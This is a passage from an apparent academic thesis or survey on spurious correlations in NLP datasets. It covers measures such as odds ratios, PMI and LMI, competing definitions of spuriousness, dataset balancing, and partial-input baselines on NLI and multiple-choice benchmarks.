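*UNMASK* reports a much lower odds ratio for negation and contradiction in MultiNLI, 2.86, where 1 would mean no correlation. It uses a longer list of negation words, which includes "not" and contractions such as "don't", and it compares contradictions with both neutral pairs and entailments. Odds ratios from two studies are comparable only if both define the feature and the comparison group the same way.

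A high odds ratio can belong to a very rare feature. The highest of the ten odds ratios that *UNMASK* lists for MultiNLI is 10.01, for pairs with "always", "all" or "every" in the premise and "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis. This feature's precision for contradiction is 83%, but it covers only 1% of contradictions. In 88.5% of entailments, the premise and hypothesis share more than two words, but that feature's precision for entailment is only 39%, in a sample where a third of pairs are entailments. *UNMASK* ranks features by an average of precision, coverage and the logarithm of the odds ratio, which is a reasonable compromise, though the equal weights are arbitrary.

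Another family of measures comes from information theory. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of how many times more common a label l becomes when a word w is present:

PMI(w, l) = log( p(l | w) / p(l) )

For a given label, p(l) is the same for every word, so PMI ranks words in the same order as precision. But PMI gives the highest possible score to a word that appears only once, with that label. Gururangan and colleagues avoided this in their study of SNLI by adding 100 to each word's raw count for each label. A word that appears five times, always in contradictions, then counts as 105 contradictions out of 305, or 34%, barely more than a third.

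Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, used local mutual information (LMI) instead, which multiplies PMI by how often the word and the label occur together:

LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) · log( p(l | w) / p(l) )

Schuster et al. (2019) applied local mutual information (LMI) to FEVER, a dataset of claims for a model to check against evidence from Wikipedia. The top phrases for refuted claims were "did not", "yet to" and "does not". Pointwise mutual information (PMI) can overrate rare phrases, whereas LMI can give very common phrases high scores even if they predict little. For example, "to be" ranked eighth, although only half of its appearances were in refuted claims.

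Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, proposed log-frequency LMI, a version between the two. It replaces p(w, l) with the logarithm of the number of times the word and label occur together, so a word that occurs with the label ten times as often no longer gets ten times the weight.

The table compares the measures on five two-word phrases from SNLI, with contradiction as the label. The counts, the precision, and most of the LMI and log-frequency scores come from Román Jaimes, and the other figures follow from them. The LMI column uses counts instead of probabilities, which doesn't change the ranking.

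| Phrase | Count | Precision | Coverage | Odds ratio | PMI | LMI | Log-frequency LMI | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody has | 340 | 100% | 0.2% | infinite | 1.10 | 374 | 6.5 | 26 |
| nobody is | 1,784 | 100% | 1.0% | infinite | 1.10 | 1,962 | 8.3 | 60 |
| is sleeping | 3,737 | 86% | 1.8% | 12 | 0.95 | 3,097 | 7.8 | 68 |
| in the | 33,127 | 42% | 7.6% | 1.5 | 0.23 | 3,269 | 2.2 | 33 |
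| man is | 56,721 | 36% | 11% | 1.1 | 0.08 | 1,472 | 0.8 | 13 |

The two "nobody" phrases tie for first by precision, PMI and the odds ratio, although one is five times as common as the other. "Man is" ranks first by coverage but hardly predicts the label. LMI ranks "in the" just above "is sleeping", log-frequency LMI ranks "nobody is" first, and z ranks "is sleeping" first.

The full rankings differ just as much. "Nobody is" is the only explicit negation among the 15 phrases with the highest LMI for contradiction. The top 15 by log-frequency LMI also include "no one", "are no", "nobody has" and "is no", and all 15 have a precision of at least 83%. This second list excludes "is sitting", which appears 8,039 times with a precision of 59%.

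Román Jaimes calls "in the" uninformative and treats its disappearance from the list as an improvement. The phrase is a weak clue, but its z of 33 is far too high for chance, and it appears in many more sentences than "nobody". A short list of strong clues was more useful to Román Jaimes, who wanted a language model to rewrite examples containing them. Measuring how much all the clues in a dataset reveal about its labels would require counting the weak ones too.

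### Checking a long list of candidates

A Bonferroni correction makes even one false alarm unlikely, but it misses many weaker correlations. Controlling the false-discovery rate is less strict, because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged features. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Each test yields a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no correlation. The researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and flags every feature up to the last position k where the p-value is at most kα/m. Here α is the chosen limit on the false-discovery rate.

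*UNMASK* applies this procedure to 172 candidate features and MultiNLI's three labels, which makes 516 tests. At a level of 0.05, Bonferroni would require every p-value to be below about 0.0001. Under Benjamini–Hochberg, the tenth-smallest p-value could be as high as about 0.001. The p-values come from Fisher's exact test, which directly calculates the probability of such lopsided counts. It is safer than z for rare features because z relies on an approximation that needs a large n.

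These corrections account for the number of tests, but the top features in a long ranking still tend to look more strongly correlated with the label than they are, because some of them ranked high partly by chance. Measuring them again on examples not used to select them corrects for this. *UNMASK* does this by splitting its sample in two and keeping only features that are significant and have a large enough odds ratio in both parts.

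In a similar check, FEVER's phrases remained good predictors of the refuted label. In the training data, 83% of the appearances of "did not" were in refuted claims, compared with 90% in the development data. The share rose from 87% to 97% for "refused to" and fell from 78% to 68% for "does not". By contrast, *Fool Me Twice* (2021), whose dataset uses claims from players of a game, reports that no phrase strongly predicted the refuted label in both the training and the development data. The top ten phrases looked fairly random. A researcher who looked only at the training data might have mistaken them for artefacts.

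A correlation in the training data can be much too strong to be luck and still be weaker in the test set. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, studied a task in which a model has to choose which of two assumptions connects a reason to a claim. The strongest single-word cue they found was "not". When only one of the two assumptions contained it, that assumption was correct in 65% of roughly 800 training cases, which gives a z of about 8.5, but in only 52% of test cases.

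Niven and Kao call these percentages the cue's "productivity". They use "coverage" to mean the share of all examples, whatever their label, in which the cue could help, so their coverage figures aren't comparable with those above.

If a correlation also appears in held-out data, it comes from how the data were collected rather than from chance in one sample, but it may not hold in data from another source.

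### Features richer than single words

All of these measures work for any feature that is either present or absent, including the make of a scanner or a length above some threshold. For single words, the list of candidate features is the vocabulary, but a list of word combinations quickly becomes too long to search without some structure.

*ShortcutLens* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) searches for templates made up of one or two words, their parts of speech and the distance between them. One template is "the", then any one word, then "will", which matches "The men will all leave." Dropping a detail makes the template more general, for example by letting any verb replace "will". These templates can find fixed phrases and simple grammatical patterns, but they can't describe how a hypothesis changes its premise.

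*Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2022) can describe such changes because it learns a grammar from each dataset. The grammar is a set of rules, each with a probability, for expanding abstract symbols into other symbols or words. For sentence pairs, the rules generate both sentences at once. A rule might produce "man" in the premise and "woman" in the hypothesis, or it might represent an added word by producing nothing in the premise and "sad" in the hypothesis.

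The method has four steps:

1. Adjust the rule probabilities to make the training sentences as likely as possible, without using the labels.
2. Find the most likely tree of rules for each example.
3. Treat every complete branch of a tree, down to the words, as a feature that other examples either have or lack.
4. Rank these features by their mutual information with the label, then group similar ones together.

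Mutual information, unlike PMI, averages over all the labels and over examples with and without the feature:

I(Z; Y) = Σ p(y, z) · log( p(y, z) / (p(y) p(z)) )

The variable z is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent, and the sum runs over both values of z and every label y. A rare feature gets a low score even if its precision is perfect, because it helps predict the label for so few examples.

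In a sample of 65,000 SNLI training pairs, 1,235 replaced the subject with an opposite, such as "man" with "woman" or "dog" with "cat", and 91% of these were contradictions. Another 1,945 added an adjective such as "tall" or "sad", and 72% of these were neutral. In a set of film reviews, the grammar grouped numerical ratings such as "4/10" with letter grades and star ratings. Researchers had previously documented only the numerical ratings. The grammar also showed that negative reviews mention the film's length almost three times as often as positive ones.

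Friedman and colleagues compared the SNLI features with simpler versions that ignore which word replaces which. For example, a simpler feature that requires only "man" in the premise and "human" in the hypothesis also matches "A man is feeding ducks" with "A man is feeding a human," where "human" replaces "ducks." The simpler features appeared in more examples but predicted the label less well. The original features may not be artefacts, since replacing "man" with "woman" often does produce a contradiction. Friedman and colleagues leave it to the dataset's users to decide which patterns are undesirable.

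The method also takes a lot of computing time, which, for a pair of sentences, grows with the cube of each sentence's length. Friedman and colleagues therefore used only pairs whose lengths in words multiply to less than 225, which covers about 80% of SNLI, so they could have missed artefacts that occur mainly in long sentences. There are also roughly as many candidate features as there are words in the training data, so some would correlate with the label by chance. This makes a check on held-out data especially important.

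### What trained models do with these words

All the measures so far describe datasets without involving a model. Gardner and colleagues made a first attempt to connect these measures to models. They took language models already trained on SNLI or on RTE, a much smaller language-inference dataset, and gave them a single word as the premise or the hypothesis, leaving the other sentence empty. Among the words assigned to each label, they compared the 50 with the highest z-statistics to the 50 with the lowest.

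The SNLI model gave the label a higher probability for the high-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. For entailment in RTE, the difference was only 2.2 points, which Gardner and colleagues attributed to RTE's smaller training set. The SNLI results suggest that the model had learned the correlations, including some of the weaker ones.

These single-word results don't show that the model relies on the same words when it reads full sentences, as Gardner and colleagues acknowledge. A single word paired with an empty input is unlike anything in the training data, and it gives the model no other evidence to use. A strong correlation also doesn't guarantee that a model uses the feature. When *UNMASK* tested two models trained on MultiNLI, it could not confirm that either relied on the feature with the odds ratio of 10.01.

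## Is every correlation between a simple feature and the label spurious?

The answer depends on the definition of "spurious", and researchers use several. Counting words shows that "amazing" is more common in positive film reviews and "not" in contradictions, but it doesn't show whether a model should ignore either word. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) makes the general point that no statistic computed from the texts, a feature and the labels can show whether a correlation comes from the quality the label should capture or from something else, such as how the texts were selected. Deciding that takes an assumption from outside the dataset. Researchers make different assumptions, and according to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), they still have no agreed formal definition of a shortcut feature.

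### Competency problems

Gardner and colleagues hold that every such correlation is spurious if the task is meant to test language understanding. They call a task a competency problem if no single feature carries any information about the label. With two labels, this means that for every feature xᵢ

p(y = 1 | xᵢ = 1) = 0.5

Only combinations of features then give information about the label. In most of their analysis a feature is a single word, a choice they admit is somewhat arbitrary.

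A review containing "amazing" is more likely to be positive, but a competent reader wouldn't judge a review by that word alone, because it can also appear in a negated, sarcastic or metaphorical sentence. A model that does so has learned how often reviewers use "amazing" in praise rather than how words combine into meaning. Similarly, a competent reader wouldn't choose an NLI label just because the hypothesis contains "not", since the word can appear with any of the three labels.

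This argument depends on the purpose of the model. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that relying on "amazing" is useful if the goal is to classify film reviews accurately. It is a problem only if the goal is to find out whether a machine understands how people express sentiment. Even then, the argument has a gap, because the fact that a good reader doesn't rely on "amazing" alone doesn't mean the word should be equally common in positive and negative reviews. A reader can know that "amazing" usually signals praise and still understand "hardly amazing".

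### The causal view

Another approach is to ask what would happen to the label if someone changed the feature and nothing else. If the label would stay the same, the correlation is spurious. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give the example of changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food", which shouldn't affect a prediction of sentiment. They turn this into a requirement on the model, called counterfactual invariance:

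f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

Here Z is a property that shouldn't matter, X(z) is the text as it would have been if Z had the value z, and f is the model's prediction.

A property that doesn't affect the label can still correlate with it, for two reasons. One is confounding, where a third factor influences both. If books get more positive reviews than other products, and book buyers are more likely to mark reviews as helpful, then positive reviews will tend to have more helpful votes. The other is selection. Suppose a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do, horror will predict a high rating.

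On the causal view, "amazing" and "not" are usually not spurious. Changing "The film was amazing" to "The film was dreadful" changes the sentiment. In the SNLI contradiction "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks", deleting "not" removes the contradiction with a premise about a woman selling sticks.

Even under the causal view, Veitch and colleagues say, an analyst has to decide which dependencies are spurious for a given use. For example, using a film's genre to predict a review's sentiment may be reasonable in one application but not in another.

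### Why the two views disagree

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, compares these views using an artificial language of short restaurant reviews. Each review consists of a food, a verb that may be negated, and an adjective, as in "the pizza was amazing". Replacing "pizza" with "sushi" never changes the label, but if 80% of pizza reviews happen to be positive, "pizza" still predicts positive sentiment. Both views count this correlation as spurious.

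They disagree about the verb and the adjective. Eisenstein leaves the rate of negation as a variable, but suppose, for illustration, that half the reviews are positive and 10% of each kind use negation. Positive reviews then mostly say "was amazing", with a few saying "wasn't disappointing", and negative reviews mostly say "was disappointing", with a few saying "wasn't amazing". Negation alone doesn't help predict the sentiment, but 90% of the reviews with a favourable adjective are positive.

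To make the adjective uninformative without changing the positive reviews, 90% of the negative ones would have to be of the type "wasn't amazing". But then 90% of the reviews with "wasn't" would be negative, so the negation would be informative. Both words are uninformative only if exactly half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones use negation. Real reviewers don't write like that, and a larger grammar would add more conditions of this kind. Even in the perfectly balanced case, adding "not" to a review reverses its sentiment, so a feature can affect the label without being informative. The reverse is also possible, as with "pizza".

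Eisenstein concludes that identifying the harmful correlations takes knowledge of the task. He also points out that neither view separates "wasn't" from "amazing" in this example, even though one of the main reasons researchers became interested in spurious correlations in language was that they found negation predicts contradiction. Someone who wants a model to learn that "amazing" is positive, but not that "wasn't" is negative, needs another reason to treat the two words differently.

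### Necessary but not sufficient

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, offer such a reason by separating features that are irrelevant to the label from those that a reader needs but can't rely on alone. They use two probabilities from the theory of causation. The probability of necessity (PN) applies to examples that have the feature and the label y. It is the chance that the label would change if something else replaced the feature. The probability of sufficiency (PS) applies to examples that have neither, and is the chance that adding the feature would produce y:

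PN = P( Y(X ≠ x) ≠ y | X = x, Y = y )

PS = P( Y(X = x) = y | X ≠ x, Y ≠ y )

Y(X = x) is the label the example would have if feature X had the value x. Both probabilities are averages over the contexts in which the feature could appear.

The title "Titanic" in a film review has a probability of necessity (PN) and a probability of sufficiency (PS) of about zero, since replacing it with another title rarely changes the sentiment, though it can in a sentence like "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic". The word "not" in NLI has a high PN and a low PS. If the premise describes a sum that grows over time, "The differential will not grow" is a contradiction, and a reader has to see the "not" to label it correctly. The PS is low because adding "not" to a hypothesis often doesn't produce a contradiction, since a negated sentence can also follow from its premise.

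Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as 1 − PS. They admit that under a strict reading of this definition, almost every feature in language is spurious, because context can nearly always override it. In practice, they would accept a feature as non-spurious if its PS is high. Their example is the sentence "the movie is brilliant", which would make most reviews more positive if added to them. The word "amazing" would probably also have a fairly high PS.

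*UNMASK* takes a different position on negation. It defines a spurious correlation as any association between a feature and a label, which would include sentiment words. But after finding no sign that its models relied on sentiment words, it argues that these words correlate with the label because they are what the task measures, whereas negation in NLI is logically independent of the label. Negation is independent only in the sense that "not" doesn't determine the label by itself. Removing it changes the right answer for many pairs.

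The disagreement is easier to resolve if we follow Joshi and colleagues in treating the correlation as having two sources. Negation affects what a sentence means, and crowd workers also used it as an easy way to write contradictions. The crowd workers' habit probably explains much of the correlation's strength in SNLI and MultiNLI. A model should therefore use "not" to interpret a sentence, without predicting contradiction from the word alone.

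This makes robustness harder to test. A researcher can test robustness to an irrelevant feature by changing it and checking that the prediction stays the same. Changing a necessary feature often should change the prediction, so the researcher needs other examples that have the feature but a different label, and those examples differ in other ways too. Joshi and colleagues show this with word overlap, another necessary feature. On pairs where most of the hypothesis's words appeared in the premise but the premise didn't entail the hypothesis, RoBERTa was right 93.6% of the time for MultiNLI and 56.2% for HANS, a test set built to expose reliance on overlap. The HANS pairs also contain constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, so overlap alone may not explain the errors.

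### Will the correlation hold where the model is used?

Many researchers care less about why a correlation exists than about whether it will last. Sreekumar and Boddeti, for instance, describe spurious correlations in terms of models learning unreliable features. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, formalise this idea by dividing the input into a core part and a spurious part. In training, the spurious part adds information about the label beyond what the core part provides, but in deployment it adds none.

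Their own application is unusually clear-cut because theory identifies which information can't matter, and language has no comparable theory. They predict which of two optimisation algorithms will do better on a problem, where both algorithms use only the order of the values they are given. Stretching the values without changing their order therefore doesn't affect which algorithm does better. A model using all the available features had an R² (the share of variation it explains) of 0.85 on ordinary test problems and 0.23 on stretched ones. A model limited to features that stretching doesn't affect scored 0.45 on both.

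This deployment view is common. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* examines how 287 papers explain what is wrong with spurious correlations. Some papers give several reasons:

| Reason | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| The correlation doesn't generalise to new data | 44% |
| The feature isn't relevant to the task | 36% |
| Using the correlation causes harm | 28% |
| A person wouldn't use it | 18% |
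| The correlation isn't causal | 4% |

The study also finds that researchers rarely specify which new data they have in mind. This omission is serious because any correlation will fail on some possible dataset. A correlation might hold for photographs from another city but fail for photographs from another continent.

The causal and deployment views can also conflict. The moon affects both the tides and the brightness of the night, so brightness predicts the tidal range reliably without causing it. Someone who only wants good predictions has little reason to avoid it. Veitch and colleagues show that the two views can agree if only the non-causal association changes between the training data and the new data, while the causal relationships and the share of each label stay the same. Under some further conditions, the counterfactually invariant model that does best on the training data is then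 also the best invariant model for the new data.

On the deployment view, "amazing" is a fairly safe feature because it will probably predict praise in next year's film reviews, though less well on a website full of sarcasm. The word "not" is riskier. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes negation as correlated with contradiction in crowd-written training data but not in text produced under more natural conditions. If so, the correlation is harmless for a model used only on SNLI but spurious for one used to check claims in news articles.

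### Can editing examples balance every word?

If every single-word correlation is spurious, dataset builders should try to make each word equally common under every label. One way is to have people edit existing examples and then label the results. Gardner and colleagues work out when this succeeds, starting from their model in which a person discards mismatched examples with probability r. For a given word, two more quantities matter:

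- e is the share of edited examples with the word in which the editor added it.
- s, the edit sensitivity, is the share of edited examples with the word in which the edit changed the label.

If the word was already there, the original label was 1 with probability 1/(2 − r). If the editor added it, the original label was equally likely to be 0 or 1. The edit then reverses the label with probability s. Rearranging their result gives

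p(edited label = 1 | word) − ½ = (1 − e)(1 − 2s) · (1/(2 − r) − ½)

The last bracket is the imbalance before editing, so (1 − e)(1 − 2s) is the fraction that remains. This gives their Proposition 1, that the edited data are balanced for this word if and only if r = 0, e = 1 or s = ½. If r = 0, there was no bias to remove. Setting e = 1 would require editors to add every word to examples that lacked it, which makes no sense for language. That leaves s = ½, so editors should aim to change the label about half the time.

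The proposition assumes that the features, the chance of editing each one and the chance of changing the label are all independent. Gardner and colleagues say that people's edits can't realistically meet this condition, and they treat the result as a guideline. For example, if editors add "amazing" only when they turn a negative review into a positive one, then e = 1 and the formula predicts perfect balance, but every edited review with "amazing" is positive.

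Gardner and colleagues compared the guideline with existing edits to two datasets, BoolQ (yes/no questions about a paragraph) and IMDb (film reviews). In BoolQ, the median edit sensitivity over words was 0.429. Many words in the original questions were correlated with the positive label, but after editing, almost none had a label split that differed significantly from even. In IMDb, every edit changed the label, so the sensitivity was 1.00, and the edited reviews showed about as many artefacts as the originals.

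Both results fit the formula. A sensitivity of 0.429 leaves at most 14% of the imbalance. A sensitivity of 1 reverses the correlation for words that editors leave alone, so if 80% of the reviews containing a word were positive before editing, 20% are positive afterwards. Combining the original and edited reviews could balance such words, but it wouldn't balance a word like "amazing" if editors removed it whenever they made a review negative. Two datasets are weak evidence, though, and BoolQ's short questions differ from IMDb's reviews in other ways besides edit sensitivity.

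### Should dataset builders balance everything?

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that complete balance is impossible without destroying the dataset and would be undesirable anyway. Their first argument uses four training examples: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so the data are balanced. But a model can memorise the four pairs, and it will then get "not very good" wrong because it has learned that "very good" is positive.

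A dataset builder could also balance pairs of words. But then "very good" would have to appear in negative texts as often as in positive ones, and the same reasoning applies to groups of three or more words. If every combination up to the length of the longest text is balanced, a model has nothing left to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate level of balance would remove all the spurious correlations and still keep enough information.

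Their second argument is that people need default assumptions because speakers leave so much unsaid. For example, we assume that people are usually happy to receive a gift and that "amazing" usually expresses praise. A model trained on perfectly balanced data wouldn't learn these defaults, so it would have no basis for a prediction when the context is unclear.

Defaults can also mislead models. Schwartz and Stanovsky gave a RoBERTa sentiment model the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which could be praise or a complaint. The model classified it as positive with 99.99% confidence. Schwartz and Stanovsky would prefer models to abstain or ask for more information in such cases, and they recommend training data with more negation, sarcasm and metaphor.

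These arguments are convincing against balancing every feature, but not against balancing some, which Schwartz and Stanovsky agree can help models generalise. They also make an exception for social biases, where they don't want models to have a default. Dataset builders can also balance a test set without balancing the training data. A test in which "amazing" is equally common in positive and negative reviews would show whether a model uses the context, while the model could still learn the word's usual meaning from ordinary text.

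Some evidence supports partial balancing. Gardner and colleagues examined a subset of SNLI that an earlier method had classified as ambiguous. Models trained on this subset had generalised better, and it contained far fewer words correlated with the label than a random sample of the same size. The examples may also be more useful for other reasons, so this doesn't show that balance caused the improvement.

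In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) tested balancing more directly. They trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was smaller or larger than 5, and added a strip of red or blue noise whose colour predicted the answer. They then tested the networks on images where colour and answer were unrelated. Without balancing, accuracy was 72% overall and 38% on the combination of colour and answer where the network did worst. Balancing colour and answer in the training data raised these figures to 88% and 84%.

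Balancing worked much less well in two variations. When the images also contained a green cross whose position was correlated with the answer, and the researchers balanced only the colour, worst-group accuracy was 56%. When the colour depended on both the answer and the property they had balanced, worst-group accuracy was 0%. Balancing one feature can therefore work well if that feature is irrelevant and separate from everything else that matters, but a builder has to know how the data arose to tell whether it is.

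Necessary features, such as word overlap, are harder to deal with. Joshi and colleagues trained RoBERTa only on MultiNLI pairs with high word overlap, with every label equally common, and then tested it on pairs with low overlap. It did badly, especially on entailments, even though overlap did not predict the label in its training data. When they repeated the experiment with "!!", an irrelevant feature they had added to the text, performance hardly changed. They explain that entailments with low overlap require different knowledge, such as that northern Canada is cold. For features like overlap and negation, more varied examples are probably more useful than equal label counts.

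### Four features under each definition

*The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* points out that many minority groups are frequent targets of online abuse. A correlation between "gay" and toxicity may therefore hold wherever a moderator uses the model, in which case the deployment view gives no reason to object to it. But a model that relies on this correlation will flag harmless comments by and about gay people. The causal view explains the problem better, since a harmless comment stays harmless when "gay" is replaced with "straight".

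The metal token in chest X-rays is not a necessary feature, because moving it doesn't change the patient's lungs. But it would remain a good predictor for a model used only at the same two hospitals, as long as their pneumonia rates stayed the same.

The table applies each definition to these features. The entries are typical cases, since the answer can vary from one example to another.

| Feature | Competency problems | Causal view | Joshi and colleagues | Deployment view |
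|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not" in NLI | Spurious | Not spurious where removing it changes the label | Spurious, but necessary | Spurious if the new texts use negation differently |
| "Amazing" in film reviews | Spurious | Not spurious | Mostly not spurious, because it is often sufficient | Not spurious for similar reviews |
| "Gay" in a toxicity dataset | Spurious | Spurious if another identity term would leave the label unchanged | Spurious and usually irrelevant | Not spurious if the correlation persists, though using it can do harm |
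| Hospital tag on an X-ray | Not covered, since the thesis is about language | Spurious | Spurious and irrelevant | Spurious at a new hospital, but not at the same hospitals with unchanged pneumonia rates |

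## How much of the label can be predicted from part of the input?

A partial-input baseline is a model given only part of each input, too little to do the task as intended. If it still predicts the labels better than chance, that part must contain clues to them. Word counts and odds ratios deal with one feature at a time, whereas a partial-input baseline combines many weak clues into a single score without anyone having to list them first. But the score alone doesn't identify the clues or show whether they are spurious.

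### How to run a partial-input baseline

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe four steps:

1. Decide which part of the input to keep.
2. Cut every training and test example down to that part.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the shortened training examples.
4. Test it on the shortened test examples.

Researchers usually withhold the part that poses the problem, such as the premise in NLI or the question in a multiple-choice test. Testing each part separately is worthwhile because a premise-only model can use clues that a hypothesis-only model can't.

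The third step matters because a model already trained on both sentences has never seen a hypothesis on its own. As *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* points out, its answers might reflect the unfamiliar input instead of any clue in the hypothesis. Researchers who prompt a large language model without training it face a similar problem. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (Song and Park, 2026) replaces each word of the question with a mask symbol instead of deleting it, so the prompt keeps its usual layout.

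The training and test examples also have to be separate. In SciTail, an NLI dataset built from science questions, one sentence can be the hypothesis for several premises. If the same hypothesis appeared in both the training and test sets, a hypothesis-only model could recognise it. Small datasets often call for cross-validation, in which the researcher divides the data into, for example, five folds, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats this until every fold has been used for testing. If the dataset pairs a true and a false answer to each question, both answers belong in the same fold. Otherwise the model could learn something about a question's topic from one answer and misapply it to the other.

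The score from partial input can be compared with chance, or with the share of the most common label if some labels are more common than others. It can also be compared with the score of a model given the full input. On SNLI, RoBERTa scored 70% from the hypothesis alone and 91% from both sentences, so adding the premise raised the score by about 21 points. The full-input model could have earned the other 70 points from the hypothesis alone or by using both sentences properly.

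### Hypothesis-only models in 2018

The classifier that got 67% on SNLI used only the words and two-word phrases in each hypothesis. Gururangan and colleagues report that on MultiNLI it got 53.9% on test examples from the same kinds of text as the training data and 52.3% on other kinds, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label.

Poliak and colleagues tested ten NLI datasets. The table shows accuracy on the test set, except for the first two MultiNLI figures, which come from its development set. The last column gives the best published result at the time.

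| Dataset | How its makers got the hypotheses and labels | Hypothesis only | Most common label | Best published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | People wrote the hypotheses | 69.0% | 34.3% | 89.3% |
| MultiNLI | People wrote the hypotheses | 55.5% | 35.5% | 80.6% |
| SciTail | People labelled existing pairs | 66.6% | 60.0% | 77.3% |
| JOCI | People labelled existing pairs | 62.6% | 57.3% | – |
| ADD-1 | People labelled existing pairs | 85.3% | 85.3% | 92.2% |
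| SICK | People labelled existing pairs | 56.9% | 56.9% | 84.6% |
| MPE | People labelled existing pairs | 42.4% | 42.4% | 56.3% |
| SPR | Converted from another task | 86.6% | 65.4% | 80.6% |
| FN+ | Converted from another task | 61.1% | 57.5% | 80.5% |
| DPR | Converted from another task | 50.0% | 50.0% | 49.5% |

The hypothesis-only model's gain over always guessing the most common label was largest on SNLI, where workers wrote each hypothesis to fit a label. Clues can also come from other sources. On SPR, the hypothesis-only model beat the best published result for models given both sentences. A model might guess some of the labels for SPR hypotheses such as "The judge was aware of the dismissing" from what judges usually know. Poliak and colleagues accept that using knowledge of the world in this way may be a legitimate part of understanding language, though it isn't what NLI is supposed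 to test.

DPR shows that the result also depends on the model. Its hypotheses replace a pronoun with one of two nouns, as in "People raise dogs because dogs are obedient". A reader can often tell which version makes sense without seeing the premise, yet the 2018 model did no better than chance. A model with more common-sense knowledge might do much better on the same data.

Gururangan and colleagues called the test examples that their classifier got wrong "hard" and the rest "easy". The best NLI system they tested scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy examples but 72.7% on its hard ones. On MultiNLI, it scored 87.6% on the easy examples and 64.1% on the hard ones.

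They write that most of these systems' success comes from easy examples. This is true but uninformative, because most examples are easy. About 72% of the best system's correct answers on SNLI were on easy examples, which make up 67% of the test set. The accuracy gap of around 20 points between the easy and hard subsets is more informative. An easy example needn't be a bad one. A hypothesis that replaces "dog" with "animal" may be easy to label because of the word "animal", but it still tests whether a model knows that dogs are animals.

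### Multiple-choice tests without the question

For a multiple-choice test, the usual partial-input baseline sees only the answer options. TruthfulQA measures whether language models repeat common misconceptions. In 2025, Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that a model could do well on its multiple-choice version by picking the odd one out among the options. TruthfulQA's makers then released a revised version with one true and one false answer per question.

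In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to choose the correct option without seeing the question. If a benchmark had no training set, they trained on half of the test set and tested on the other half.

| Benchmark | Chance | Accuracy from the options alone |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, revised | 50% | 83% |
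| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 25% | 87% |
| GoldenSwag (a corrected part of HellaSwag) | 25% | 93% |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% |

The scores for MMLU and MMLU-Pro are similar, but MMLU's is 14 points above chance, while MMLU-Pro's is 31 points above. GPT-4 Turbo wrote extra wrong options for MMLU-Pro, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that machine-written options make such shortcuts worse.

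Training the baseline made a large difference. Prompting Qwen3-4B with MMLU-Pro's options, without training it, gave an accuracy of only 23%. GoldenSwag was built in a way that reduced the accuracy models could reach when prompted without the question, but the trained classifier did even better on it than on HellaSwag.

The 83% on TruthfulQA is hard to interpret because the answer options often reveal the question. For a question about eating watermelon seeds, one option is that the seeds pass through your digestive system and the other is that you grow watermelons in your stomach. Anyone who knows the facts can choose correctly without the question, and knowledge of the facts is much of what TruthfulQA is meant to test. So a language model may be using both its knowledge and clues from the wording. A classifier with no knowledge of the world can measure the effect of the wording separately.

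### Six surface features of TruthfulQA

Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, used such a classifier. It knows only six things about an answer:

- whether it opens with a negation
- how many negation words it contains
- how often it uses hedging words, which soften a claim
- its number of words
- the average length of its words
- its number of different words divided by its total number of words

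They put these features into a logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight and converts the weighted sum into a probability that the answer is true. They tested it on the revised TruthfulQA's 790 pairs of answers, using five-fold cross-validation that kept both answers to a question in the same fold. It labelled 68.9% of the 1,580 answers correctly and had an AUC of 0.715. When the researchers randomly swapped the "true" and "false" labels within pairs, the AUC averaged 0.497 (standard deviation 0.017), so luck can't explain the result.

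Most of the signal comes from negation. "No" appears in 195 true answers and 49 false ones, and "nothing" appears in 61 true answers and no false ones. Without the two negation features, the AUC falls to 0.592. The pattern arises naturally because many of the questions invite a false belief, so the correct reply is often that nothing happens or that the supposed fact isn't so. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that a general test of truthfulness shouldn't reveal so much through the wording.

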